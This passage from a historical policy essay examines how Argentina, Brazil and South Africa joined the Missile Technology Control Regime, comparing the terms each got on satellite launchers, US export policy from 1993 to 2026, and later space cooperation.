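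His evidence for "several months" is the al-Husayn, which Iraq first tested in August 1987 and began firing at Iranian cities in late February 1988. But the al-Husayn was a modified Scud, a missile Iraq had bought complete and already knew how to operate. It shows how fast a country can modify a missile it already has, but is much weaker evidence of how fast a civilian agency could turn a launcher into a missile.

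Chow's other main argument was economic. Using Brazil as his example, he estimated that a small launcher would earn back only 35% of what the country still had to invest, for a loss of $50 million in 1992 dollars. If Brazil added a larger launcher, it would lose $250 million with licensed foreign technology and $850 million without it. He generously assumed that Brazilian rockets would be as reliable as their competitors, though early small American launchers took an average of 57 flights to reach 75% reliability. Brazil could make a profit only if it also sold missiles, and only because other countries were refraining from selling theirs.

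Chow concluded that the MTCR's members could refuse to help with launchers without depriving anyone of a good business. He also thought the established launching countries should promise to put any country's satellites into orbit at a reasonable price and on time. A country that only wanted satellites would then lose little by having no launcher.

The economic argument has a weak point. Chow warned that the more money a country lost on launchers, the stronger its incentive to recover it by exporting missiles. But by his own estimate, refusing Brazil technology would increase its loss by $600 million. He expected Brazil to give up before spending that much. If it continued, it would have more reason to sell missiles than if it had received help, unless it had joined the MTCR and accepted the limits on exports.

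Chow's and Sokolski's accounts are also not independent of each other. Sokolski says he had RAND carry out the economic analysis for the Pentagon, and Chow thanks Sokolski for his comments.

### The case that the risk can be low enough

Many people in government disagreed with them. According to Chow, some MTCR members were close to selling launcher technology between 1987 and 1989. Karako traces the idea of a bargain to a 1970s study by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The study outlined a choice between helping only countries that agreed to keep their rockets peaceful and controlling exports of missile technology. The US government chose export controls because the countries that wanted launchers would not or could not keep them separate from missiles. Even so, in September 1991 Reginald Bartholomew of the State Department offered to let South Africa keep a civilian launcher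 under inspection. Colleagues, including Sokolski, had the offer reversed.

Supporters of such a bargain accept that a launcher could become a missile, but they consider how likely that is and how much warning others would get. A civilian agency has no use for a re-entry vehicle or a mobile launch truck. If the agency answers to civilian ministers, a conversion would require a political decision and then a transfer of engineers and equipment to the armed forces, which many people would notice. Open budgets, announced launches and foreign visitors make a conversion harder to hide. The risk also depends on the fuel, and Chow reports that some planners wanted to allow exports of liquid-fuel engines because they are less suited to missiles than solid-fuel motors.

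Refusing to help countries build space launchers also has drawbacks, and doesn't always work for long. Sokolski cites South Korea as a success because it promised the United States in 1991 not to acquire launchers, but he also reports that it soon asked to be released from the promise. South Korea now launches satellites on its own rocket.

Much of the disagreement is about which future government to plan for. Sokolski and Chow planned for one that had changed its mind about giving up missiles, and a space launcher would certainly help such a government. Supporters of a bargain thought more about how to keep a government from changing its mind. A space programme with foreign partners might help, because the government would lose it by building missiles.

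### The Condor II and liquid-fuel launchers

On either view, the Condor II does not qualify as a space launcher separable from a missile. It was a secret Air Force project, and its mobile launcher and solid first stage suited quick firing. Sokolski put "space launcher system" in quotation marks when he applied the phrase to the Condor. He says that private American investment and several older US jet fighters helped persuade Argentina to give it up.

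The factory is a better test of whether a launcher can be separated from a missile, because the Radical deputies wanted to keep its fuel mixers for peaceful use under safeguards. Chow's objection applies fully here, because a finished solid motor stays ready to fire for years. Civilian ownership offered little protection while CONAE had no accurate inventory.

Liquid fuel gives more protection, but how much depends on the propellants. The rocket that carried Glenn was an Atlas, an intercontinental missile that burned kerosene with liquid oxygen. Because liquid oxygen boils away, crews had to load it shortly before launch, and the US Air Force replaced its Atlas missiles in the mid-1960s with solid-fuel ones that were always ready. The Scud also burns liquid fuel, but its propellants can be stored at ordinary temperatures and it travels by truck. Filling it still takes long enough to give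 an enemy some warning.

Chow was not persuaded by the argument about fuel. He pointed out that a liquid-fuel launcher on a fixed pad could still threaten any country on Earth if its owner fired first. He also thought that giving countries liquid-fuel engines would sustain launcher programmes that might otherwise have ended. Both points are fair, but a state that can only strike first from a visible pad is itself in a dangerous position, and few governments would choose to build a missile force that way.

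A launcher that burns liquid oxygen, run by a civilian agency in a country with no missile programme, seems to pose a modest risk, and other countries would probably have a year or more of warning if it were being turned into a missile. A solid-fuel launcher programme run by an air force is already close to a missile programme. Argentina later chose liquid fuel for its Tronador launcher project, while Brazil's VLS burned solid fuel.

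### American policy from 1993 to 2026

American support was nearly indispensable for joining the MTCR, so US policy largely determined what new members could keep. In August 1993, the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. May Ease Export of Rocket Technology* reported that the Clinton administration was completing plans to allow sales of space technology under stronger safeguards. The newspaper also reported that, within two days, five senators, including John Glenn of Ohio, had written to the White House to oppose any loosening of controls for launcher programmes.

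The policy that the administration announced on 27 September was a compromise. The White House's *Nonproliferation And Export Control Policy* (1993) committed the United States to support new members that enforced effective export controls and agreed to "abandon offensive ballistic missile programs". It did not require them to give up launchers. For launchers it set different rules inside and outside the regime:

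- The United States would not support any launcher programme in a country outside the MTCR.
- It would not encourage new launcher programmes in member countries either, because they raised questions about both proliferation and "economic viability".
- It would nevertheless consider exports for members' peaceful launcher programmes case by case.
- It would keep a strong presumption against exporting complete launchers or their major components to any country.

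The doubts about proliferation and economics match Chow's two main findings, but the policy did not go as far as his advice to refuse all help. The policy also made membership more valuable to a country with a launcher, since only members could hope to get American parts. Argentina joined two months later without a launcher. The policy's wording was loose enough to allow the different terms that Brazil and South Africa got in 1995.

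In practice the United States was stricter than "case by case" suggests. Vann Van Diepen, a former senior State Department official on non-proliferation, explains in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* that officials counted a launcher programme as new if the United States had not supported it before 1987. American exports therefore generally went only to the European Space Agency and Japan.

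President Biden changed the policy on 3 January 2025, in a memorandum whose full text the government did not release, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The White House summarised the changes in *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025). Under the guidance, the United States considers exports of Category I launcher technology to "select and vetted" partners case by case, for both governmental and commercial programmes. It still refuses to export complete production facilities. It also keeps its general policy against supporting Category I military missiles in countries outside the MTCR, but this policy does not cover launchers, according to the summary.

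The summary doesn't say outright that non-members can now get help with launchers, but that is the natural reading, and Van Diepen shares it. Western governments have long opposed Iranian and North Korean launchers on the ground that a launcher is effectively a missile. Van Diepen objects that the United States gives up this argument if it now helps some non-members with launchers while refusing them missiles. He also expects other suppliers to use the same discretion to help their own friends. The Guidelines have always left such decisions to each government, as the memorandum's defenders can point out, but that doesn't answer his worry about what other governments will decide.

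Most of the other recent changes concern drones and do not change the rules for launchers. In July 2020 the first Trump administration began treating some large drones that fly no faster than 800 km/h as Category II (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*). On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft (Kuramitsu, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, 2025). A Commerce Department rule of January 2026 made some civilian drones easier to export but kept the old limits on drones able to carry 500 kg over 300 km (Arnold & Porter, *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements For Certain Civil UAV Exports*, 2026).

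President Trump addressed space launchers on 20 August 2026, in the White House's *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026). The policy's aim for export controls, quoted in CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch*, is to "enable United States export opportunities for space transportation-related capabilities to allies and partners". The policy does not itself change any licensing rule. According to the National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues National Space Transportation Policy*, it gives the State and Commerce departments 120 days to review export policy for launch technology, and any changes to the controls must be consistent with non-proliferation.

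The 120 days end on 18 December 2026. Boucher (2026), in *U.S. space transportation policy leaves Canada's export status open*, reports that Canada's position under American export controls will remain unsettled until mid-December, even though it is a close ally and helped to found the MTCR.

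## The terms given to Brazil and South Africa

Brazil and South Africa joined the MTCR within a month of each other in 1995. Each had been developing a solid-fuel satellite launcher that used technology common to ballistic missiles. Since September 1993, American policy had required new members to give up offensive missiles but not launchers, so both countries could in principle have kept theirs. Brazil kept its launcher, but South Africa had already announced the end of its own after American officials withdrew an offer similar to the terms Brazil later got.

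### Brazil's launcher and its military relatives

Brazil began developing sounding rockets, the Sonda series, in the 1960s with American help. The largest, the Sonda 4, could lift 300 to 500 kg to an altitude of 700 to 1,000 km. In 1979 the military government adopted a space plan to develop Brazilian satellites, a rocket to launch them, and a launch site at Alcântara on the northern coast. The rocket, the VLS (*Veículo Lançador de Satélites*), used technology from the Sondas. According to *Brazil's Accession to the MTCR* (Bowen 1996), the VLS was to have four solid-fuel stages and put 200 kg into an orbit 750 km up.

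The chief of staff of Brazil's armed forces chaired the commission that ran the space plan, and an Air Force research centre helped lead development of the VLS. In the mid-1980s two arms firms, Avibras and Orbita, began developing ballistic missiles from Sonda technology. Avibras's SS series and Orbita's MB/EE series both included versions with ranges from 150 to 1,000 km. The SS-1000 was to carry up to 1,000 kg over 1,000 km, twice the Condor II's payload over the same distance.

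Like the Condor II, the missiles that Brazil later promised to drop were unproven and underfunded. FAS reports a ground test of the SS-150 in December 1986, but knew of no flight by the longer-range versions as late as 1995. Iraq, the firms' best customer, took about 40% of Brazil's arms exports between 1985 and 1989, but they lost that business after its war with Iran ended. Zaborsky (2003), in *The Brazilian Export Control System*, writes that arms exports fell from almost $1 billion a year in the mid-1980s to $3 million in 1994, and that the country's three main arms firms, including Avibras, were effectively bankrupt by the early 1990s.

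Foreign governments still had reasons to worry. Brazilian engineers reportedly helped Iraq extend the range of its Scuds, and Libya reportedly offered a $2 billion arms deal in exchange for help with missiles. Brazil also had a secret nuclear weapons programme. Richard Speier's *A Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for Missiles?* cites Brazilian press reports from the early 1980s that the VLS was meant to be able to deliver a nuclear warhead. Speier, who had helped negotiate the MTCR as a Pentagon official, strongly opposed the terms Brazil got.

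### The embargo and the ways round it

The United States refused to support the VLS and persuaded its MTCR partners to stop exporting launcher technology to Brazil. In 1989 the French company Arianespace, to strengthen its bid to launch two Brazilian satellites, offered Brazil the liquid-fuel Viking motor and the ability to manufacture it. American officials objected that Brazil had a history of making military rockets from civilian space technology, and the Bush administration persuaded the French government to drop the deal. A liquid-fuel motor is less suitable for a missile than the solid-fuel motors Brazil was already making, but the MTCR Guidelines ruled out the manufacturing part of the offer.

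In June 1992 the United States prepared to publish a list of foreign missile projects that American exporters could not supply without a licence. According to a cable from the Brazilian Embassy in Washington (1992), the list included the Sonda 3 and 4, the SS-300, the SS-1000, the MB/EE series and the VLS. In a note to the list, the United States said that its policy did not permit exports for any Brazilian missile or launcher. It also praised Brazil for agreeing to international nuclear inspections and for its interest in the MTCR, which had sent a team to Brazil that April.

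The embargo did the most damage to Brazil's work on guidance. A Pentagon study in 1992 found that the VLS was particularly limited in inertial navigation and control, and Bowen concludes that the embargo almost halted the programme. Colonel Thiago Ribeiro, who managed the VLS at the aeronautics ministry, admitted to a São Paulo newspaper that his team had turned to the black market. As Furniss reported in *Flight International*, Ribeiro said that Brazil had bought technology from Russia, France, Italy and Germany, and even parts from the United States. It had bought guidance parts and software instead of a complete unit, and he claimed that his engineers had mastered the technology.

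Bowen doubts the reports of successful smuggling because guidance was still one of the main difficulties in 1996, when the first launch slipped to 1997. But Brazil may well have had the parts without being able to make them work together. The Condor II's engineers had roughly the same problem in 1988.

Russia also supplied carbon fibre, a material for rocket motor casings. The Clinton administration determined in May 1995 that this was a transfer of advanced missile technology, for which American law required sanctions. It told Congress in a secret memo that it would waive them. According to the *Nonproliferation Review*'s survey *Ballistic, Cruise Missile, and Missile Defense Systems* (1995), Russia had promised to stop the sales, and American officials wanted to encourage Brazil to join the MTCR.

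Brazil had promised in February 1994 to follow the regime's guidelines. One of its officials now argued that the promise covered selling missile technology but not buying it. The argument was legalistic but correct, since the guidelines restrict only exports. But the distinction didn't help South Africa, whose state arms company the United States had penalised in 1991 for buying missile technology from Israel.

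### How Brazil got in

Brazil negotiated over its launcher for more than three years. On 29 May 1992 Reginald Bartholomew of the State Department led a delegation to Brasília. In a cable a week later, the Brazilian Foreign Ministry (1992) described the space programme as possibly the most delicate point in the talks. The ministry wanted the new understanding to bring Brazil "specific benefits", and accepted that Brazil would first have to ratify its nuclear inspection agreement and bring its export controls up to international standards. The Americans proposed an exchange of letters to settle the arrangements and "compensations", whereas Menem had publicly disclaimed any reward for Argentina.

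President Fernando Collor's government sent Congress an export-control bill in 1992, but the remaining steps took until October 1995:

- **10 February 1994:** A law created the Brazilian Space Agency (AEB), a civilian body that replaced the military-chaired commission. That month Brazil also announced that it would follow the MTCR's guidelines and intended to join.
- **December 1994:** The government announced controls on missile-related exports, pending a law.
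- **August 1995:** President Fernando Henrique Cardoso declared that Brazil no longer had, made or intended to trade in "long-range military missiles" able to carry weapons of mass destruction.
- **5 October 1995:** The Senate passed the export-control bill, which Cardoso approved on 10 October as Law 9112.
- **11 October 1995:** The MTCR's members voted to admit Brazil.

Brazil put the new civilian agency, the AEB, above its VLS launcher programme but left much of the work with the same people in the armed forces. Zaborsky found in 2003 that the AEB and the Air Force ran the programme jointly under an Air Force brigadier general, Tiago Ribeiro, who was apparently the colonel who had described the black-market purchases. An Air Force colonel was also in charge of Alcântara at the end of 1995.

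Cardoso worded his declaration with similar care. He renounced only "military" missiles, so the declaration did not cover the VLS, even though the VLS shared their technology.

Law 9112, only two pages long, requires licences for listed military and dual-use goods, and lets officials apply the same controls to unlisted goods that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction or their missiles. Offenders risk fines of up to twice the value of the transaction and one to four years in prison. Zaborsky thinks the law is rather vague but says it contains every vital element of an export-control system. According to the Missile Technology Control Regime (1995), the law took effect on the day the plenary meeting opened in Bonn. The members voted one day later, when nobody could yet know how well the law would work.

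The members admitted Brazil on condition that the SS-300, SS-600 and SS-1000 projects had ended. Zaborsky describes a broader American condition, that Brazil forgo all Category I missiles, which would also cover Orbita's larger designs. Brazil could continue developing the VLS launcher. Bowen's account mentions no demolition or foreign inspection of plants. Demolishing the solid-fuel plants would have ended the VLS too, so members who let Brazil keep the launcher had to trust it not to use the same technology for missiles.

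Brazil had several motives for accepting. Argentina's cancellation of the Condor II had removed one of Brazil's main reasons for having missiles, and Bowen adds that it hoped for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. But Brazilian officials spoke most about technology. Senator Hugo Napoleão said that the new law would let Brazil acquire sensitive technology abroad. Ronaldo Sardenberg, the strategic affairs secretary, expected membership to allow German help with the VLS. Another potential supplier of guidance was Sagem, which had also been on Consen's list for the Condor II.

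### South Africa's rockets and the 1991 sanctions

Unlike Brazil, which developed its missiles from research rockets, South Africa derived its launcher from a missile. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Africa Missile Overview*, South Africa worked with Israel in the 1970s and 1980s on a long-range missile that might carry nuclear warheads. In July 1989 it launched what it called a "booster rocket" from its southern coast. The Wisconsin Project's *South Africa Missile and Nuclear Milestones*, a timeline by an American group that tracks the spread of weapons technology, identifies the rocket as a modified Israeli Jericho missile. South Africa admitted a second flight in November 1990 but insisted the rockets were boosters for a peaceful space programme.

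The planned satellite launchers were called the RSA-3 and RSA-4. President F.W. de Klerk weakened the claim that they were purely civilian when he told parliament in March 1993 that South Africa had been ready in the late 1980s to test a medium-range missile capable of launching satellites. In the same speech, he revealed that the country had built and later dismantled six nuclear weapons.

The United States imposed sanctions on Armscor, South Africa's state arms company, in September or October 1991 (sources differ) for importing missile technology from Israel. For two years Armscor could not get American licences for controlled goods, win American government contracts or sell its products in the United States. President Bush waived the penalties on Israel because he didn't want to upset a coming Middle East peace conference. But he got Israel to promise tighter export controls, and in January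 1992 Israel announced that it would no longer cooperate with South Africa on ballistic missiles. South Africa then lost its main source of foreign help, as Argentina had when Consen collapsed.

The sanctions surprised Bush. Sokolski, who took part in the negotiations for the Pentagon, recalls that de Klerk telephoned Bush within 48 hours to protest. Bush was then trying to get other sanctions on South Africa lifted as a reward for its progress towards majority rule, so Bartholomew hurriedly made his offer of an inspected civilian launcher. The State Department's specialists on South Africa helped overturn the offer because they opposed any favour to the white minority government.

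American negotiators then presented harsher terms at a two-day meeting in Cape Town. The sanctions would stay until South Africa stopped importing missile technology and controlled its exports, and the United States would support its entry into the MTCR only if it abandoned the launcher. Harry Schwartz, South Africa's ambassador to the United States, objected that he had been told the opposite in Washington. Others said they had already invested too much to stop.

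At dinner that evening Pik Botha, the foreign minister, asked what his country would get for giving up its rocket. Richard Clarke of the State Department offered membership of the MTCR and of "the family of nations". Botha wanted more because ending the project would put many people out of work. Sokolski then offered him the resources that South Africa would free by cancelling the rocket, up to a billion dollars and over 1,000 trained aerospace engineers. He said the rocket would lose money whatever happened.

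Sokolski comes off well in his own account, but later events broadly fit it. The government heard a briefing on RAND's economic study, stopped subsidising the launcher and told its managers to make it profitable. The managers spent a year looking for satellite customers in Europe and found almost none. Officials at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) also warned that they would have difficulty approving new loans if the state continued to fund the project.

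Botha gave commercial reasons in public, while Western diplomats told reporters that American pressure had been decisive. One diplomat said that Washington did not want an African National Congress (ANC) government, friendly with Libya and Cuba, to have the technology, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Africa Missile Chronology* (2011). An envoy thought South Africa was about a year from perfecting a rocket able to carry a warhead more than 1,200 miles (about 1,900 km). The two explanations are compatible, since a rocket with no customers is easier to give up under pressure.

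### How South Africa ended its launcher

The South African government announced on 30 June 1993 that it was abandoning the launcher. Some sources give later dates. The SA Communication Service's *South Africa Becomes a Member of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995), an official notice issued the day after the country's admission, gives the date as 30 June 1995, and one entry in the chronology repeats it. But the notice also says that South Africa had been applying the regime's controls since that announcement and had applied for membership in December 1994. Reuters and Agence France-Presse reported the decision on 30 June 1993, so 1995 is almost certainly a misprint, and June 1994 is also too late. The confusion with 1994 is understandable because South Africa signed a formal agreement with the United States that year.

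South Africa signed the agreement with the United States on 3 October 1994, five months after Nelson Mandela became president. McCurry (1994) announced the terms for the State Department the next day in *U.S. and South Africa Sign Missile Non-Proliferation Agreement*. South Africa committed to the MTCR's export guidelines, and a joint statement set out the steps for ending its launcher programme. The agreement also let South Africa temporarily import space launchers for satellite launches when it was agreed that this would not contribute to missile proliferation.

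South Africa did not keep a launcher programme, though this clause may explain the common impression that it did. The clause would allow a foreign company to bring its own rocket to South Africa and launch it there, but would not allow South Africa to resume building the RSA rockets. In December 1992 a Russian centre had offered to launch nine South African satellites on a surplus SS-20 missile, and the clause seems designed for arrangements of this kind. Denel, the state-owned group that had taken over most of Armscor's subsidiaries, tried in 1997 to revive the space programme with foreign partners, hoping to sell the use of its aerospace facility. This may have added to the confusion.

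South Africa dismantled its programme more thoroughly than Argentina did. The main contractor, Houwteq, took apart its rocket components and collected technical data from its subcontractors. Somchem, which made the solid fuel, disposed of its remaining propellant and rocket casings. With financial support from the State Department, workers cut the steel out of the pits where Somchem had cast large motors and sealed the pits with concrete. Denel demolished its large X-ray equipment, a type that Argentina was trying to keep in September 1993.

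In November 1994 the State Department committed $500,000 to removing the buildings at Rooi-Els, where South Africa had tested rocket motors on the ground. The chronology lists most of the dismantling under June 1993, but the American payments show it continued until at least the end of 1994. The Wisconsin Project's *South Africa Gives Up Nukes and Missiles; Now Gets High-Tech Imports* dates the demolition of the key sites to the summer before South Africa joined the MTCR.

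Botha had been right to worry about jobs. In March 1994 sixteen nuclear scientists threatened to reveal weapons secrets unless they received $1 million in unemployment benefits. Armscor obtained a court order to silence them, arguing that their revelations could jeopardise the talks on joining the MTCR. Sokolski also reports that American officials soon worried that South African engineers were offering their skills in the Middle East. The engineers were free to do other work, as he had promised Botha, but nobody had arranged any for them.

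The MTCR's members admitted South Africa on 13 September 1995. The United States had already given it part of its reward in June 1994 by raising its trading status to that of Hungary and the Czech Republic. But the State Department still banned defence sales to Armscor and Denel because of an American indictment for smuggling, and Mandela spent two years trying to have the ban lifted. Denel's managing director, Johan Alberts, called it "totally unfair". Armscor did not settle the case until February 1997, when it pleaded no contest and paid a fine of $1 million.

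### The three bargains compared

| | Argentina | Brazil | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the rocket | A new missile using European technology | Sounding rockets | An Israeli missile |
| Full flights before entry | None | None by the VLS | Two, in 1989 and 1990 |
| The plant | Went to CONAE; some machines still in dispute two months before entry | Stayed in use | Demolished or sealed |
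| Export controls in force before entry | 19 months | 1 day under the law; about 10 months under interim rules | 11 to 16 months, depending on which regulation one counts |
| Pressure through credit | American threats | None in Bowen's or Zaborsky's account | IMF warnings |
| Main return | American support over debt; permission to buy technology | Prospect of foreign parts for the VLS | Better trading status |

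Argentina and South Africa made similar bargains, giving up hardware under American pressure when they needed foreign credit. South Africa gave up more, because it had already flown its rocket and it demolished equipment that Argentina tried to keep. Its government also seems to have controlled its arms industry better than Menem controlled the Air Force. The chronology records nothing like the hidden launchers and guidance parts that delayed Argentina's dismantling.

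Brazil gave up less than Argentina or South Africa. It dropped missiles that its arms firms could no longer afford, passed an export-control law and put a civilian agency in charge of a space programme that the Air Force still helped to run. In return it got a chance to buy what its VLS satellite launcher lacked, but no guarantee that it could.

### Why Brazil got better terms

The most obvious difference between Brazil and South Africa is nuclear weapons. South African engineers had built bombs and a missile that might carry them, so a launcher was more dangerous in South Africa than in Brazil. But if countries had been allowed launchers for good nuclear conduct, South Africa would have had the better claim. It had dismantled its bombs, joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and opened its sites to inspectors. Brazil did not ratify the treaty until 1998, and the American secretary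 of state was still urging it to sign in February 1996, according to a cable from the Brazilian Foreign Ministry (1996).

American fear of who might inherit South Africa's rocket better explains the difference in terms. US officials expected the ANC to take power soon and did not trust its allies. Brazil's future looked safer to them because it had just moved from military to civilian rule and was on better terms with Argentina. This fear explains the pressure on South Africa before 1994 better than it explains the agreement of October 1994, which the United States signed with Mandela's government.

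Commercial prospects don't explain the difference. Chow's study for RAND used Brazil as its example of a country certain to lose money on launchers, and the same study helped persuade South Africa to stop. The Los Angeles Times' *Brazil's Dream of Space Power Draws Near* (1995) reported that Brazil's government had just decided to look for a foreign rocket for a new satellite rather than try to speed up the VLS.

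Brazil did have a better launch site than South Africa. Alcântara is about 250 km from the equator, where the Earth's rotation carries a rocket eastwards at about 465 metres per second. At South Africa's test range, about 34.6° south, the speed is 465 × cos 34.6°, or about 383 metres per second. The difference of about 80 metres per second is only 1% of the speed needed for low orbit. Alcântara has a larger advantage for satellites that orbit above the equator, because a rocket launched from further south has to use fuel to change direction. This made the site attractive to foreign launch companies, which was a reason for Brazil to keep the site but not its own VLS rocket.

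Timing helped Brazil a good deal. South Africa announced the end of its launcher three months before the Clinton administration adopted its policy, and Argentina had shipped most of the Condor II by then. Brazil had not yet promised to follow the MTCR's guidelines. But South Africa's binding agreement came a year after the policy, under which the United States could have let the country keep a launcher. Washington had no reason to reopen a concession it had already won, and the policy also discouraged new launcher programmes.

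The American change of policy was therefore the immediate cause, and Speier explains it by pointing to an "astonishingly strong Brazil lobby" inside the American government. He says this lobby had tried to weaken the MTCR while its founders were still negotiating it. Before 1993, according to Speier, applicants had to end any programme the regime was targeting, and only Brazil stood to gain immediately from the new policy. He was a committed opponent of that policy, and his claim about a lobby is hard to check. Still, the administration was willing to waive sanctions in 1995 to bring Brazil into the regime.

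Bargaining strength probably explains this. Brazil's economy was larger than those of all other South American countries combined, and it had been a major arms exporter, so an MTCR without it would have had a large gap. Brazil could also wait, because the embargo slowed the VLS but did not stop it, and Brazil went on buying parts from Russia and on the black market while it negotiated. South Africa's government was short of money and needed to attract billions in foreign investment, and it had little time because it was preparing to hand over power.

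The best explanation for the different terms seems to be that Brazil was important enough for the United States to want it in the regime, and that it held out until American policy had moved towards its position. How dangerous the rockets were matters less. In 1991 Bartholomew was ready to let South Africa keep a launcher derived from a missile, but his colleagues stopped him because they objected to launchers in general and to favouring that government.

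### The complaint of unequal treatment

Speier made the complaint most sharply, shortly before Brazil joined. He wrote that Argentine commentators were asking whether their country should have been allowed to turn the Condor into a launcher to match the VLS, and that the policy was "hardly equitable" to South Africa, which was then dismantling its launcher. He wanted to refuse Brazil as well, not to give the other two countries their rockets back. Equal treatment could also have meant letting Argentina keep its fuel plant, as the Radical deputies had wanted.

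The Clinton administration's defenders could reply that it required every new member to end its offensive missiles. Brazil ended the SS series just as Argentina ended the Condor II, and Argentina had no separate launcher to lose. This defense is fair for the missile but weaker for the factory, because Brazil could go on making large solid-fuel motors while the Americans were asking Argentina to hand over its fuel mixer.

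Menem's government did not press the grievance. In May 1995 some American officials feared that the waiver for Brazil would lead Argentina to revive the Condor. Instead, Argentina supported Brazil's entry, which it could have vetoed as a member. Bowen and Porteous (1996), in *Ballistic, Cruise Missile, and Missile Defense Systems*, record that Cardoso announced on 15 October that he would thank Menem for sponsoring the application. Two weeks later the two countries agreed to set up an arrangement for joint projects. Argentina would probably not have done this if it had felt cheated, though it also had reasons to want Brazil bound by the same export rules.

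South Africa has a better case than Argentina for saying that it was treated more harshly than Brazil. It was developing satellite launchers, and an American under secretary had offered to let it keep them on conditions close to those Brazil later met. The United States then required South Africa to abandon them in return for its support. The South African rocket had already flown as a missile, while Brazil's VLS had never flown at all, and this is the strongest argument for treating the two countries differently. But Brazil's space programme had also produced missile designs, and rockets derived from it had reached Iraq. A rule based only on the risk of proliferation seems unlikely to have separated the two countries so sharply.

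Brazilian military officials told the Los Angeles Times that the developed countries had shut Brazil out to corner the launch market. Monserrat Filho (1993), a Brazilian jurist, accepted that stopping the spread of ballistic missiles was important, but argued that the MTCR in effect decided which countries could reach space and that this eroded the principles of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. The regime never forbade Brazil to build a launcher, but Brazil could not yet make its own guidance systems, so an embargo on them came close to a ban.

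The leniency towards Brazil did not lead it to resume developing ballistic missiles. Zaborsky wrote in 2003 that Brazil was not pursuing a ballistic missile programme and that Washington no longer worried it would convert its space launchers into missiles, though Washington still doubted Brazil's ability to protect dual-use technology. In 2001 Avibras had announced a cruise missile with a range of 300 km and a payload of 200 kg, which was too small a payload for Category I.

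## What space cooperation followed

Foreign partners could offer launch services, help with satellites and their data, and the technology to build a launcher to a country that gave up its missiles. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all got satellites into orbit on other countries' rockets. By the end of 2025 none of them had launched one on its own rocket, and the MTCR's other members had shared little launcher technology with them. The lack of shared technology may not have caused these failures, since Argentina spent very little on its launcher and Brazil's failed for separate reasons.

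### Argentina's satellites and ground station

CONAE signed agreements with NASA in August 1991, within about three months of its creation. The US embassy had made resolving the Condor II issue a condition for the joint satellite, so Argentina probably could not have cooperated with NASA in this way while it kept the missile.

The joint satellite was SAC-B, built for solar physics and astrophysics. NASA launched it on 4 November 1996 with a Pegasus XL, an American rocket released from an aircraft in flight. Argentina had waited five years for the launch, and with it the United States kept its side of the agreement. According to NTI's chronology, the satellite reached orbit, but a power failure in the rocket's third stage left it attached to the stage. It couldn't recharge its batteries from its solar panels and stopped working within hours, after a few orbits.

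On 29 August 1996 a Russian rocket put µSAT-1, a $1.1 million satellite for taking photographs, into orbit. Twenty engineers at the aeronautics institute in Córdoba had built it, and most of them had worked on the missile. This is the best-documented case of Condor II staff moving to civilian space work, though it involved only a small part of the workforce.

Later missions went better. CONAE's *Misiones satelitales de observación de la Tierra y acceso al espacio* (2018) lists most of them.

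| Launch | Satellite | Carried by | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1998 | SAC-A | Space Shuttle | Testing equipment |
| November 2000 | SAC-C | American Delta rocket | Earth observation |
| June 2011 | SAC-D/Aquarius | American Delta rocket | Measuring the saltiness of the sea, with a NASA instrument |
| October 2018 | SAOCOM 1A | SpaceX Falcon 9 | Radar images, in partnership with Italy |
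| August 2020 | SAOCOM 1B | SpaceX Falcon 9 | As above |
| April 2026 | ATENEA | NASA's Artemis II mission | Measuring radiation and testing long-distance communication |

SAC-C worked for almost 13 years, far longer than planned, and observed the Earth together with three NASA satellites. ATENEA, a satellite about the size of a shoebox, had to send data from up to 70,000 km away. According to the magazine Orbita, ATENEA tested its long-range radio links and confirmed that navigation signals could be used at high altitude.

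Falda del Carmen became the centre of this work. In September 1997 Di Tella opened a ground station there, the third of its kind in Latin America. Argentina had relied on a Brazilian station for satellite images since an Air Force station closed in the 1980s, and it could now receive its own. In 2026 about 460 engineers and specialists in Córdoba were working on satellite programmes, according to *La startup que mima el Gobierno de Javier Milei* on the news site Letra P. The promise to convert the plant to peaceful use was kept in a sense, although the new work had little to do with rockets.

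The Condor II's cancellation explains less of this cooperation as time goes on. The missile could block a joint satellite in 1991, but giving it up did not earn Argentina its place on NASA's Artemis II Moon mission 35 years later. The mission carried small satellites from Argentina, Germany, Saudi Arabia and South Korea, according to El Cronista's *Argentina se sube a la misión Artemis II de la NASA*, and Saudi Arabia is not a member of the MTCR. *Festejo ajeno y motosierra*, an opinion article on the website of the Argentine television channel C5N, traces Argentina's place on the mission to the Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles for exploring the Moon that Argentina signed in July 2023.

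### Argentina's launcher, from 1998 to 2026

In March 1997 Conrado Varotto, CONAE's president, proposed building a satellite launcher with Brazil, but no joint rocket followed. On 9 December 1998 he and Andrés Cisneros, the deputy foreign minister who had defended the Condor's cancellation the year before, announced a national launcher. They called it VENG, the Spanish initials of "new generation space vehicle", and planned to fly it in 2003. Varotto wanted $60–70 million from the government over four years and expected private investors in launch services to provide most of the financing. The newspaper *Clarín* reported in its headline that the United States had approved the plan.

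The government did not provide the money. Menem set up a company, also called VENG, to build the rocket, but its work never got beyond theoretical calculations, according to La Nación's *Probaron en secreto un cohete argentino*. Argentina defaulted on its debts at the end of 2001. Two years later an economy ministry report recorded that the government had cancelled the launcher and the conversion of Falda del Carmen for it to prioritize satellites.

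President Néstor Kirchner revived the project in 2007 under the name Tronador. His decree of 11 April let scientists at public institutions join it outside their normal working hours in return for a share of VENG's future profits. The company's operating budget that year was 900,000 pesos (about $300,000). The economy ministry assigned another 26 million pesos (about $8 million) from 2008, still far less than Varotto had asked for.

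The first Tronador, a liquid-fuel rocket less than four metres long, flew near Bahía Blanca in early July 2007 after a failed first attempt. CONAE flew a second in May 2008. The next version, the Tronador II, was to put more than 200 kg into an orbit 400 km up. The MTCR restricts only exports, and a launcher of this size would belong in Category I, so La Nación was mistaken when it wrote that the design fell just inside the international limits.

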